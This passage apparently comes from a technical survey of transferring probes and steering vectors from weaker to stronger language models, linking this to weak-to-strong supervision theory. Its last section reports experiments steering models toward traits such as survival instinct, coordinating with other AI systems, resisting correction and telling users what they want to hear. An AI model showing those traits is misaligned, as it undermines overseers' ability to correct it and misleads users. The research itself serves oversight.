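Aᵀ = VΣ⁻¹UᵀH

The offset a is then the strong model's average activation minus A times the weak model's. Dong and colleagues leave the offset out, although they call their map affine. They found that the direct solution generally worked better than gradient descent.

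The trouble with this solution is that it divides by the singular values. If the activations barely vary along some axis, it divides by a tiny number and can turn noise into large weights. And if there are fewer recorded activations than the weak model has dimensions, infinitely many maps fit the data equally well. Ridge regression deals with both problems by penalising large weights:

Aᵀ = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹GᵀH

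An axis with singular value σ now gets a factor of σ / (σ² + λ) instead of 1/σ. With λ = 1, the factor falls only from 0.1 to 0.099 for an axis with σ = 10, but from 10 to 0.099 for an axis with σ = 0.1.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the same regression to vectors other than raw activations. It scales λ to the variance of the source vectors and chooses the final value by cross-validation, which tests the fit on data left out of it. Heavier penalties bring the map closer to the best pure rotation (the orthogonal Procrustes map), and cross-validation selected heavy penalties. The rotation kept 85% of the ridge map's effect.

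Another safeguard is to compress the activations before fitting. For the different task of editing facts across languages, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reduces each side to p principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and fits a ridge map between them. If Z holds the compressed source activations, the penalty is

λ = 0.01 × tr(ZZᵀ) / p

or 1% of the average variation per component. With 50 components, the map has 2,500 entries. A full map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B, whose activations have 2,304 and 3,584 numbers, has about 8.3 million. The drawback for concept transfer is that nothing outside the 50 components gets through, and a concept that seldom comes up in ordinary text may contribute little to them.

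Chen and colleagues train the upward and downward maps together. Writing up(g) for Ag + a and down(h) for Bh + c, they minimise

‖up(g) − h‖² + ‖down(h) − g‖² + α‖down(up(g)) − g‖² + α‖up(down(h)) − h‖²

with each term averaged over the entries of its vector. The last two terms penalise the maps for failing to undo each other, and α = 1 gave a good balance. Separate regressions generally don't undo each other. Suppose each model had just one number, scaled to the same spread, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Both regressions would have a slope of 0.8, and a trip up and back would shrink everything to 0.64 of its size.

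For the Pythia models, fitting the paired maps took about a sixtieth of the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features) on the smaller model, not counting the compute used to record the activations. Chen and colleagues could have trained the maps to improve next-token predictions directly, but that would have meant passing gradients through large parts of both models.

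### Steering goes up and probing goes down

A steering vector is a change in activations, so it goes through the upward map and becomes Av. Researchers usually rescale it to length 1 and use the same strength at every token. Chen and colleagues instead set the strength separately for each token. For a steering vector u of length 1, they replace h with

h + (z − h · u)u

where z is the average of h · u on text with the desired behaviour. Every token then has the same component z along u. They recompute z in the strong model after a transfer, which means running some examples of the behaviour through it.

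For a probe, the strong model's activations go down to the weak model's space, and the weak probe reads them there:

w · (Bh + c) + b = (Bᵀw) · h + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the strong model, with weights Bᵀw and offset w · c + b. Once these are computed, the weak model no longer needs to run.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* calls these two rules the steering law and the probe law. They give the same vector when the map is an orthogonal Procrustes map, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. Maps fitted by regression also stretch and shrink vectors, so a probe and a steering vector need different rules even if they start as the same vector in the weak model.

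The offset a drops out of a steering vector because the vector is a difference between two activations:

(Ag₁ + a) − (Ag₂ + a) = A(g₁ − g₂)

Adding the offset back would add the same vector to every concept's direction, including both v and −v, which should have opposite effects. Chen and colleagues leave it out. Bello and colleagues' formula includes it, and their vectors still worked, perhaps because the offset was small compared with Av. In a probe, the offset c doesn't change the direction Bᵀw, but it does move the threshold between "yes" and "no".

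MATCHA's map is nonlinear and depends on the prompt, so there is no single matrix to apply. To steer a strong model with a weak model's vector, MATCHA maps the strong model's activation into the weak model's space, adds the vector there, and maps the resulting change back to the strong model's space.

### A worked example

Suppose the weak model has two numbers per activation and the strong model has three. Both read four unlabelled texts:

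| Text | Weak activation | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (5, 0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 2) | (5, 2, 4) |

The averages are (2, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Subtracting them leaves weak activations of (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and strong activations of (−2, −1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (−2, 1, −2) and (2, 1, 2). GᵀG is then 4 times the identity matrix, so least squares needs only sums and a division by 4. For the first column of A, multiply each strong vector by the first number of its weak partner and add up the results. The total is (8, 0, 4), which gives (2, 0, 1). The second column comes to (0, 1, 0) in the same way. The matrix therefore turns any (g₁, g₂) into

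(2g₁, g₂, g₁)

and the offset is (3, 1, 2) − (4, 1, 2) = (−1, 0, 0). For text 1, the map predicts (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 2). The other three predictions are also wrong by 1 in the third number and right in the first two. Overall, the map explains 86% of the variation in the strong activations.

Suppose the labelled examples are two detective stories, with weak-model activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two other stories, with activations (2, 0) and (2, 2). The means are (3, 2) and (2, 1), so their difference is v = (1, 1), and the steering vector for the strong model is Av = (2, 1, 1). Adding the offset by mistake would give (1, 1, 1), which points about 19 degrees away from Av.

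Least squares in the other direction gives a downward map that turns (h₁, h₂, h₃) into (h₁/2, h₂), with an offset of (0.5, 0). A weak probe with the score g₁ + g₂ − 4 has its threshold halfway between the two kinds of story. Transferred to the strong model, it becomes

0.5h₁ + h₂ − 3.5

and gives the four unlabelled texts scores of −3, −1, −1 and 1, exactly as the weak probe does. Sending the probe's weights through the upward map instead would give 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, which scores the texts 4, 12, 4 and 16 before any offset. Text 3 is now level with text 1, although the weak probe puts it level with text 2.

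### Everything transferred fits inside the weak model's dimensions

In the example, every steering vector from the weak model has the form (2s, t, s), so its third number is half its first. Every transferred probe has the form (s, t, 0), so it ignores the third number of an activation, h₃. But h₃ − h₁/2 is 1.5 for texts 1 and 4 and −0.5 for texts 2 and 3, so a native probe could use h₃ to separate the two pairs perfectly. Neither a linear probe on the weak model nor a transferred probe can do this, because the weak activations form a square with each pair at opposite corners.

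In general, if the weak model's activations have d numbers, A has d columns, and every transferred steering vector is a combination of those columns. Every transferred probe is likewise a combination of the d columns of Bᵀ. From Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B, transferred directions can therefore span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions, leaving at least 1,280 out of reach. This limits where the transferred directions can point, but it doesn't cap the number of concepts at 2,304, since models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap. If the strong model's own direction for detective stories lies partly outside the reachable subspace, a transfer can recover at most the part inside.

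Using several weak layers could raise the limit. Bello and colleagues outline a map with a separate matrix for each weak layer, but they didn't train one because of the computation required. MATCHA averages the weak layers before converting them, so its predictions for any one strong layer still have at most d dimensions, although they can lie on a curved surface.

Chen and colleagues stitched models together to measure how much information their maps lose. They ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activations into the other model's space, and ran the rest of the other model on the result. The table gives the loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better.

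| Stitching test | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, intact | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model, intact | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller into larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Larger into smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Smaller, mapped up and back down | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger, mapped down and back up | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

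Stitching Gemma-2 2B into the 9B model gives a loss of 3.28, against 2.36 for the intact 9B. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 11 tokens, and 3.28 to choosing among about 27. The rank limit can't explain all of this increase. The stitched model also does worse than the intact 2B, so some of the 2B's information was either lost in the map or reached the 9B in a form its later layers couldn't use well. The 2B's early layers may also never have computed some of what the 9B's later layers normally use.

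Mapping the 9B's own activations down to 2,304 dimensions and back up gives a cleaner measure, because the 2B's lack of knowledge doesn't affect the result. The loss is 2.66, which is 0.30 above the intact model's, while the stitched model's loss is 0.92 above it. Some of the 0.30 is probably fitting error. Mapping the 2B's activations up to 3,584 dimensions and back down adds almost no loss, since the larger space can easily hold 2,304 dimensions.

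Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders. One trained on Gemma-2 2B left 21% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained. After the transfer, it left 42% unexplained in the 9B model, partly, they say, because of the rank limit.

### Signs that a transfer has gone wrong

The first sign of a bad map is poor reconstruction on text left out of the fit. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variation. A value near zero means that the map does about as well as always predicting the average activation. But a high value doesn't guarantee that the map preserved the concept, because squared error depends most on directions with a lot of variation. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure, which tend to be active often, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either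 well or badly. A more specific check is to test whether the weak probe's scores and the transferred probe's scores rise and fall together on the same unlabelled text.

If reconstruction improves much with a neighbouring layer of the strong model, the original pairing was probably wrong. A layer that suits the map can still be a poor place to steer. Testing a steering vector derived from the strong model itself at the same layer helps to distinguish the two problems. If that vector also has no effect, the map may not be the problem.

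A toxicity score alone can make excessive steering look successful, because a classifier can count a meaningless reply as non-toxic. Dong and colleagues could cut a model's toxic replies to zero by steering strongly enough, but the replies often became incoherent. They therefore tried strengths from 0.3 to 1.5 on a small validation set and chose the best. They also measured the steered models' perplexity on ordinary web text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. For Llama 2-13B, perplexity rose only from 13.58 to 14.68, so the steering had done little general damage.

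## When the two routes give the same answer, and when they differ

Weak-label fine-tuning passes answers to the strong model and representation transfer passes it a direction, but for linear probes the two methods can give exactly the same result. A short derivation shows why, and which practical choices make the results differ.

### A transferred probe as a student

Let G and H again hold the weak and strong models' activations on the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, and let w be the weights of a linear probe on the weak model. Ridge regression from the strong activations to the weak ones gives the downward map B:

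Bᵀ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀG

Under the probe law in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the transferred probe has the weights Bᵀw. Regrouping the product gives

Bᵀw = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ(Gw)

Gw lists the weak probe's scores on the inputs, apart from a constant. Ridge regression of any list of labels s on the strong activations gives the weights (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀs. The transferred probe is therefore the same linear head you would get by freezing the strong model and training on the weak probe's scores. The offsets also match if the penalty applies only to the weights.

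The worked example with four texts confirms this. The weak probe g₁ + g₂ − 4 gives them scores of −3, −1, −1 and 1. Fitting those scores to the strong activations by least squares gives 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 3.5, the same probe the downward map produced.

The map can also be viewed as a set of students, each of which learns to predict one number in the weak model's activation vector from the strong model's activations. A transferred probe adds up their predictions with the weights w. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use the same property for several weak supervisors. A linear student trained on a weighted mixture of their labels equals the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor alone.

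The equivalence requires the same inputs, squared loss, the same penalty and a linear readout from the same layer of the strong model. Under these conditions, the weak model's activations are no more useful than its scores. Transfer doesn't train the strong model on the weak model's wrong answers, but it produces the same probe as training a linear head on the weak model's scores, including the wrong ones. Transfer does save some work, because the same fitted map can be reused for every probe on the weak model.

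### The same result for steering vectors

A steering vector needs the upward map. Whatever map researchers use, each strong activation equals the map's prediction plus a residual r:

h = Ag + a + r

Averaging this over the positive examples, doing the same for the negative ones and subtracting gives

native difference of means = Av + (average r on positive examples − average r on negative examples)

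The transferred vector Av therefore differs from the native one exactly as much as the map's errors differ between the two classes.

This difference vanishes if researchers fit the map by ordinary least squares on the labelled examples and the label is a linear function of the weak activations g. Least-squares residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with every linear function of g, so if the label is such a function, they must also average zero within each class. This condition is strict. A two-valued label is exactly linear in g only if the two classes lie on two parallel planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), whereas a probe can separate classes that are much more spread out. Even when the label is linear in g, a ridge penalty leaves some correlation between the residuals and the label.

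The four texts include an example of each case. If texts 3 and 4 are the positive examples, the label depends only on g₂, and the transferred and native vectors are both (0, 2, 0). If texts 1 and 4 are the positive examples, both classes have the same average in the weak model, so the transferred vector is zero. The native vector is (0, 0, 2), which comes entirely from the residuals.

A transferred steering vector also has an interpretation in terms of weak labels. Code the correct label y as 0 or 1, and let p be the share of positive examples. The native difference of means equals

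Cov(h, y) / (p(1 − p))

where Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each activation number with the label. Now let s be the score of the weak model's least-squares probe for y. If the map also comes from least squares on these examples, then

Av = Cov(h, s) / (p(1 − p))

So the transferred vector is the strong model's difference of means, computed with the weak probe's scores instead of the correct labels.

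Under the same conditions, multiplying the transferred probe by the covariance matrix of the strong model's activations gives the transferred steering vector, up to scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives the corresponding relation within one model, where multiplying the best linear discriminant by the covariance matrix gives the difference of means, up to scale.

### What makes the results differ in practice

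Researchers usually fit the map on generic text, while weak-label fine-tuning uses examples of the task. The algebra still applies to a ridge map fitted on generic text, such as Wikipedia sentences, but the transferred probe is then the one a linear student would learn from the weak probe's scores on that text. If the weak scores are an exact linear function of the strong activations, the choice of text hardly matters. Otherwise the student has to approximate the scores, and the best approximation depends on which features tend to occur together in the text.

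*PRISM* (2026) deliberately keeps the two kinds of data apart. It transfers directions for intervening on tool-calling models from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, and fits the map only on benign inputs, without violation labels. The drawback is that the fitting data may include none of the kind of text on which the directions have to work.

Results for sparse probes, which read only a few features, may partly reflect this problem. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen and colleagues transferred such probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but not on the code and language datasets. Retraining them on the same features in the larger model restored their performance, so the features contained the needed information and the failure came from the transferred weights.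 Code and text in several languages may have been too rare in the map's training text, though this result doesn't establish the cause.

Hard labels can also make the two routes differ. Weak scores of 0.1 and 5 both become "yes", so the student no longer has the scores that the map would have reproduced. If the activations were jointly normal, rounding would change the length of a least-squares student's weight vector but not its direction. Real activations may not be jointly normal, and then the direction changes too. Cross-entropy also treats errors differently from squared loss. With soft labels and no penalty, both losses give the same probe if the strong activations can reproduce the weak scores exactly, but generally not otherwise.

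Many maps also discard part of the activations. *PRISM* reduces each model's activations to their top k principal components before fitting the ridge map. For a transferred probe, reducing the weak model's activations has the same effect as training the student on scores from a probe that ignores the discarded components, and reducing the strong model's activations has the same effect as restricting which features the student can use. If a concept lies mainly in a minor component of the weak model's activations, ordinary label training still passes it on through the scores, but the truncated map loses it.

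Smaller choices, such as how to set λ, can also make the two routes differ. Researchers may choose λ for the map by how well the map predicts all the weak activations, and λ for a student by how well the student predicts one score, and the best values can be quite different. For jointly trained maps like Chen and colleagues', the equivalence is only approximate.

### Which errors a linear student inherits

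Since a transferred ridge probe is a kind of linear student, theory about linear students applies to both routes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a strong model with frozen features and a trainable head. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels after training. If some available head matches the truth exactly, and the set of possible heads is convex, then

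student error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

where the errors are average squared differences from the truth. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.)

The proof is geometric, with the weak labels, the student and the truth as three points. The student is the nearest point to the weak labels in the set of functions it can learn, and the truth is also in that set. Because the set is convex, it contains the line segment from the student to the truth, and no point on that segment is closer to the weak labels than the student is. The triangle's angle at the student is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem. For a head that can be any linear function of the features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit.

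The theorem assumes that the student fits its labels as well as its features allow, so the misfit counts only the part of the labels that the student cannot reproduce. Fitting the labels carelessly doesn't improve the student. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for limited data and for strong models that can't match the truth exactly. One of its extra terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely tracked the misfit.

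Li and Cai divide the supervisor's error into two parts. The inherited part is the component that a linear function of the strong activations can represent, and the filtered part is the rest. The floor is the error that the student would have even with unlimited correct labels. For a student that fits by unpenalised least squares,

student error = floor + inherited error

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

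gain = filtered error − floor

When the floor is zero, the last line is Charikar and colleagues' result with an equals sign. In general, a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisors in two imaginary worlds have the same average error of 5, divided in opposite ways:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | 1 | 4 |
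| Filtered error | 4 | 1 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 |
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Student error | 3 | 6 |
| Gain | 2 | −1 |

The formulas also explain why Burns and colleagues' linear student hardly improved on a supervisor that used only some of the same activations. The student could represent everything the supervisor computed, so it could reproduce the supervisor's errors too. The random errors in their comparison followed no function a linear head could represent, so they mostly averaged out with enough examples.

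A large gain doesn't necessarily mean the student is accurate either. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisor's and student's scores are the same but the truth differs. In the first, the student's error is 4.25 and the gain is −1. In the second, the student's error rises to 8.25, but the gain is 3 because the supervisor's error is even larger. An overseer can't tell the two cases apart even with unlimited unlabelled data, and so needs at least some correct labels to know whether the training helped.

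Regularisation blurs the line between errors that a student inherits and errors that it filters. Ridge regression passes on a fraction σ² / (σ² + λ) of the labels' component along an axis with singular value σ. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after t steps passes on

1 − (1 − ηk)ᵗ

where η is the step size and k measures how strongly the activations vary along the axis. With ηk = 0.1, 20 steps pick up 88% of the component, but with ηk = 0.001 they pick up only 2%. A student can therefore avoid an error that it could represent, simply by stopping before it has learned it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse this kind of training in linear regression and show that a student can filter out noise left over from its supervisor's own training. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students' accuracy often peaks and then falls, although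 their students weren't linear.

Shrinkage can also make wrong labels better than correct ones. In an example from Li and Cai, the true value is 1 and the student always predicts half the value of its training label. A correct label gives a prediction of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, while a wrong label of 2 gives a prediction of 1, with no error. A ridge or early-stopped student trained on correct labels is therefore not a true ceiling, and the simple gain formula needs an extra term for such students.

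Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study which of the weak model's errors the strong model learns when both use ridge heads on fixed features. They focus on each model's principal representations, roughly the main components of its activations that can be estimated reliably from a sample of data. In their analysis, the harmful errors lie in what the strong model's principal representations cover and the weak model's do not. The weak model makes these errors because it lacks good features there, and the strong model can learn them through the same features that make it better than its supervisor.

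Xue and colleagues show that a student can even fit the supervisor's mistakes on its training examples without repeating them on new ones. This is a form of benign overfitting, and it happens when the errors don't align with the strong model's principal representations. An error-copying rate measured on the training examples could therefore overstate how often the student copies errors on new ones.

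They also used the overlap to derive a score that needs no correct labels. It correlated strongly with the performance of weakly supervised students across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models. This correlation can help rank pairs of models, but it doesn't contradict Li and Cai's result that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine whether a particular student beats its supervisor.

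### A worked example

The choice of text for the map can increase or reduce the error that a transferred probe inherits. Suppose the truth is x₁, the amount of detection in a story, and x₂ is the amount of violence. The weak probe's score is

x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u

where u is some quirk of the weak model. On the task's texts, x₁, x₂ and u have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and they vary independently. The strong model's activations represent x₁ and x₂ but contain nothing about u.

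The weak supervisor's error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. A linear student trained on the supervisor's scores for the task's texts learns x₁ + 0.5x₂. The student can represent violence, so it reproduces the supervisor's mistake about violence, but it filters out u. Its error is 0.25, and both the gain and the misfit are 1.

Now suppose researchers fit the map on generic text in which u rises by 0.4 on average for each unit of x₂. The map will use x₂ to predict u, so the transferred probe becomes x₁ + 0.9x₂. On the task, where u and x₂ are unrelated, its error is 0.9² = 0.81. If u instead falls by 0.4 for each unit of x₂ in the generic text, the transferred probe is x₁ + 0.1x₂ and its error is only 0.01, because the two mistakes nearly cancel.

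The table also turns the scores into yes-or-no answers, with "yes" for a score above zero. It assumes that x₁, x₂ and u are normally distributed and that the strong ceiling is 100%.

| Source of the answers | Squared error | Wrong answers | Performance gap recovered | Error-copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1.25 | 26.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Student trained on weak scores for the task | 0.25 | 14.8% | 45% | 34% |
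| Transferred probe, slope of 0.4 | 0.81 | 23.3% | 13% | 48% |
| Transferred probe, slope of −0.4 | 0.01 | 3.2% | 88% | 8% |

The student and the transferred probes differ only because they were fitted on different texts. A map fitted on the task's texts would give the same probe as training on the weak scores, with an error of 0.25. A student trained on the weak scores for the generic text would have the same error as the transferred probe, 0.81 or 0.01. So neither route inherently copies fewer of the weak model's errors.

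With a slope of m, the transferred probe's error is (0.5 + m)², which is below 0.25 only when m is between −1 and 0. If slopes of m and −m are equally likely, the average error is 0.25 + m². So in this example, it's better to fit the map on text that resembles the task unless there is some reason to expect a helpful correlation.

An overseer who has both probes can see that they disagree about violence, but unlabelled text can't show which is closer to the truth. Li and Cai's results show how little is missing. For two probes with scores t and s, the difference between their errors is

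average of t² − average of s² − 2 × average of truth × (t − s)

Only the last term requires correct labels. In the example with a slope of 0.4, unlabelled text from the task gives 1.81 − 1.25 = 0.56 for the first two terms. The last term is zero because detection and violence are unrelated, so the transferred probe's error is higher by 0.56.

A modest number of correct labels may be enough to estimate a term like this. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough to tell, with a 10% chance of error, whether a student beat its supervisor. The number needed depends on the noise and on the difference between student and supervisor. Halving that difference takes about four times as many labels.

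### How far the results extend to full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes the strong model's features, so the formulas for linear students no longer apply exactly. The main argument for applying them anyway comes from neural tangent kernel theory, in which a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model. The features of that linear model are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the output. Xue et al. and Wu et al. both cite a 2023 study by Malladi et al. as evidence that this approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models.

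If the approximation holds, a fully fine-tuned student still inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. But it has one feature per weight, perhaps billions, while a linear head on one layer has a few thousand, so the student can represent many more of these errors. How many it copies may depend mostly on which ones it learns before training stops.

Even in this case, the two routes would not be exactly equivalent. A transferred probe uses one layer's activations, while the fine-tuned student in effect uses gradients from the whole network. Restoring the equivalence would require fitting a map from those gradients to the weak model's activations. Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained model's outputs instead of from zero, which Li and Cai note adds an offset that needs separate treatment. They claim their results for fine-tuning only under the linear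 approximation, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version of the misfit result that needs neither a convex set of students nor a student that can match the truth. This makes it relevant to deep classifiers, whose possible outputs generally don't form a convex set. The result concerns averages over training runs as well as data:

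student error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit + residual

Under squared loss, the residual is proportional to the typical distance between the student's prediction and the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student, multiplied by the square root of the student's average error. The student is sure to beat its supervisor on average if the residual is smaller than the misfit. But overseers generally can't calculate the supervisors' average prediction, so they can't check this condition directly. Xu and colleagues prove that the residual vanishes for a sufficiently large student in one ridge regression example, again a linear model.

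Their analysis of cross-entropy suggests that confident students gain more from weak supervision. This fits the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which pushes a student towards its own rounded answers. Xu and colleagues also found that adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's and supervisor's probabilities in the loss, consistently improved students.

Experiments suggest that the linear results are a useful but incomplete guide to full fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues' score predicted trends even when they fine-tuned entire language models, and Burns and colleagues saw similar patterns with linear heads and full fine-tuning. However, Burns and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on weak labels made correct answers easier to read from the activations. A theory with fixed activations can't explain this, because in such a theory weak labels change only how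 the head reads the activations.

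## What experiments on transferred probes and steering vectors have found

The algebra gives the conditions under which a transferred direction matches a native one, but experiments are needed to measure how closely real maps meet those conditions. Most experiments so far measure whether a transferred vector changes the strong model's behaviour. Such a change doesn't show that transfer elicits latent knowledge, because a model can sound more cheerful or switch to French without revealing any information that the weak model lacked.

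In 2024, Dong and colleagues presented representation transfer as a form of weak-to-strong supervision that doesn't require training the strong model. They took steering vectors from chat models with 7 billion parameters and added them to base models with 13 billion or about 70 billion. The chat models had been trained to follow instructions and behave well after pretraining, which was the only training the base models had.

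### Honesty and toxicity

The honesty test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 misleading questions with several possible answers each. The model's answer is the one to which it gives the highest probability. In the toxicity test, models continued prompts that invite prejudiced remarks, and a classifier judged the replies. The LLaMA 2 results were:

| Version of the strong model | TruthfulQA accuracy, 13B | TruthfulQA accuracy, 70B | Toxic replies, 13B | Toxic replies, 70B |
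|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9% | 22.1% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Base model with a written instruction | 15.9% | 19.0% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Base model with adjusted next-word scores | 30.6% | 31.8% | 33.0% | 52.1% |
| Base model with a vector from the 7B chat model | 36.5% | 33.9% | 34.1% | 39.9% |
| Base model with a vector from the chat model of the same size | 35.9% | 28.0% | 22.5% | 33.3% |
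| Chat model | 36.8% | 30.2% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

The adjusted scores come from a rival method that also uses small models. At every word, it subtracts a small base model's scores from a small chat model's scores and adds the difference to the large model's scores, so both small models have to run alongside the large one.

With the transferred honesty vector, the 13B base model scored almost as high as the 13B chat model, and the 70B base model scored higher than its chat version. Across three series of LLaMA models, the average gain was 15.3 points at 13B and 13.3 at 70B. A written instruction to be honest lowered the LLaMA 2 scores, so prompting didn't reproduce the vector's effect, at least in models with no instruction training.

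The vector from the chat model of the same size is a useful comparison because it needs no map, although it isn't quite a native direction, since the chat model's weights differ from the base model's. On honesty, the transferred vector did slightly better than the chat model's vector at 13B and clearly better at 70B. On toxicity, it did worse at both sizes. The difference was large with the original LLaMA 13B, where 44.9% of replies were toxic with the transferred vector and 15.5% with the chat model's vector. Whether using a map makes steering less effective therefore seems to depend on the concept.

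None of the vectors reduced toxicity nearly as much as LLaMA 2's chat training did. But chat models don't always provide a good upper limit for comparison. Code LLaMA 70B's chat version gave toxic replies 93.3% of the time because it tended to repeat the prompts word for word, compared with 52.0% for the base model with a transferred vector.

Adding the honesty and toxicity vectors together weakened each effect only slightly. With both added, the LLaMA 2 13B base model scored 36.0% on TruthfulQA, and 37% of its replies were toxic.

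Dong and colleagues built the vector from TruthfulQA's own questions, which weakens the honesty result. They left out the answers and the answer choices, so the vector can't simply have transferred the correct answers, but it may have suited these questions unusually well.

A second vector, built from general facts written by GPT-4, raised the 13B base model only from 17.9% to 21.8%, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 18.6. The map wasn't the main problem, since the equivalent vector from the 13B chat model reached only 22.6%. It's still unclear why the second vector helped so much less, because GPT-4's text differed from TruthfulQA in both topic and form, with facts instead of questions. Either way, the first vector's 36.5% is a poor guide to how well an honesty vector would work on unfamiliar questions.

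### What the weak model has to contribute

Dong and colleagues found that honesty vectors from chat models worked better than those from 7B base models. With the base-model vectors, the LLaMA 2 13B base model scored 25.1% instead of 36.5%, Code LLaMA 27.2% instead of 32.9%, and the original LLaMA 25.2% instead of 30.8%. Dong and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the concept and that chat training makes a model express it. If so, an overseer needs a weak model that someone has already trained well in the behaviour.

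Honesty vectors transferred from five chat models also improved the original LLaMA 7B, which scores 17.6% without steering. Vectors from three versions of LLaMA 2 raised the score to between 25.1% and 30.2%, while those from Mistral and Gemma raised it to only 21.4% and 23.4%. Yet Mistral's chat model was itself more accurate on TruthfulQA than LLaMA 2's (35.1% against 31.2%), so a more truthful source doesn't necessarily give a better vector.

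Dong and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture and amount of pretraining data. But only two sources came from outside the LLaMA family, so other explanations are hard to rule out, such as differences in how the models split text into tokens. All the models were also of similar size, so the test doesn't show how well a vector would transfer from a weak model in one family to a strong model in another.

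Two results suggest that the strong model must already have a concept for a transferred vector to work, because the vector pushes the model along a direction it already has and can't add a missing concept. The two Pythia models that were too small to supply useful emotion vectors didn't benefit from the larger models' vectors either. Dong and colleagues also took emotion vectors from the finished Amber-7B model and added them to versions saved earlier in its pretraining. The vectors had more effect on the later versions.

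This is encouraging for elicitation, which aims to use the strong model's own concept. But the emotion tests measure only whether a vector pushes the model's answer toward an emotion. Dong and colleagues gave the models short scenarios and asked which of six emotions each one involved. To test the fear vector, they used scenarios that involved one of the other five emotions and counted how often the model answered "fear". In one example, LLaMA 13B was steered with a fear vector from LLaMA 7B and called an unexpected token of appreciation frightening, a wrong answer that counted as a success.

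### Using a map on a concept it wasn't fitted for

Dong and colleagues fitted their maps on Wikipedia sentences. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, instead fitted maps on texts about particular concepts and tested whether a map for one concept would work for another. They transferred vectors for eleven concepts among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

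Seven of the concepts are traits of AI systems, with 50 test questions each. Every question has two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 assigned to that answer. The transferred vectors came from Qwen2.

| Trait | No steering | Native vector | Transferred, map fitted on the same trait's texts | Transferred, map fitted on another trait's texts |
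|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 79.0% |
| Accepting correction | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Making things up | 81.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 74.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.6% |
| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Refusing requests | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

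When the map was fitted to the same trait's texts, the transferred vector gave almost exactly the same results as the native one. This match probably follows from the method rather than from near-perfect transfer. Huang and colleagues had between 290 and 1,000 pairs of texts for each trait, so at most 2,000 texts, while each activation in these models contains at least 3,584 numbers. When each activation has more numbers than there are texts, least squares can generally find a map that predicts every activation exactly, so the transferred difference of means has to equal the native one. The same would happen if the source model's activations were random numbers.

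As controls, Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a random matrix and, where the two models' activations had the same length, also tried using no map. The resulting vectors did no better than no steering in 23 of 35 comparisons, and in the other 12 the probabilities were close to the 50% expected from guessing. So an arbitrary vector doesn't work, but these controls don't distinguish a map that captures a real correspondence between the models from one that merely reproduces the native vector.

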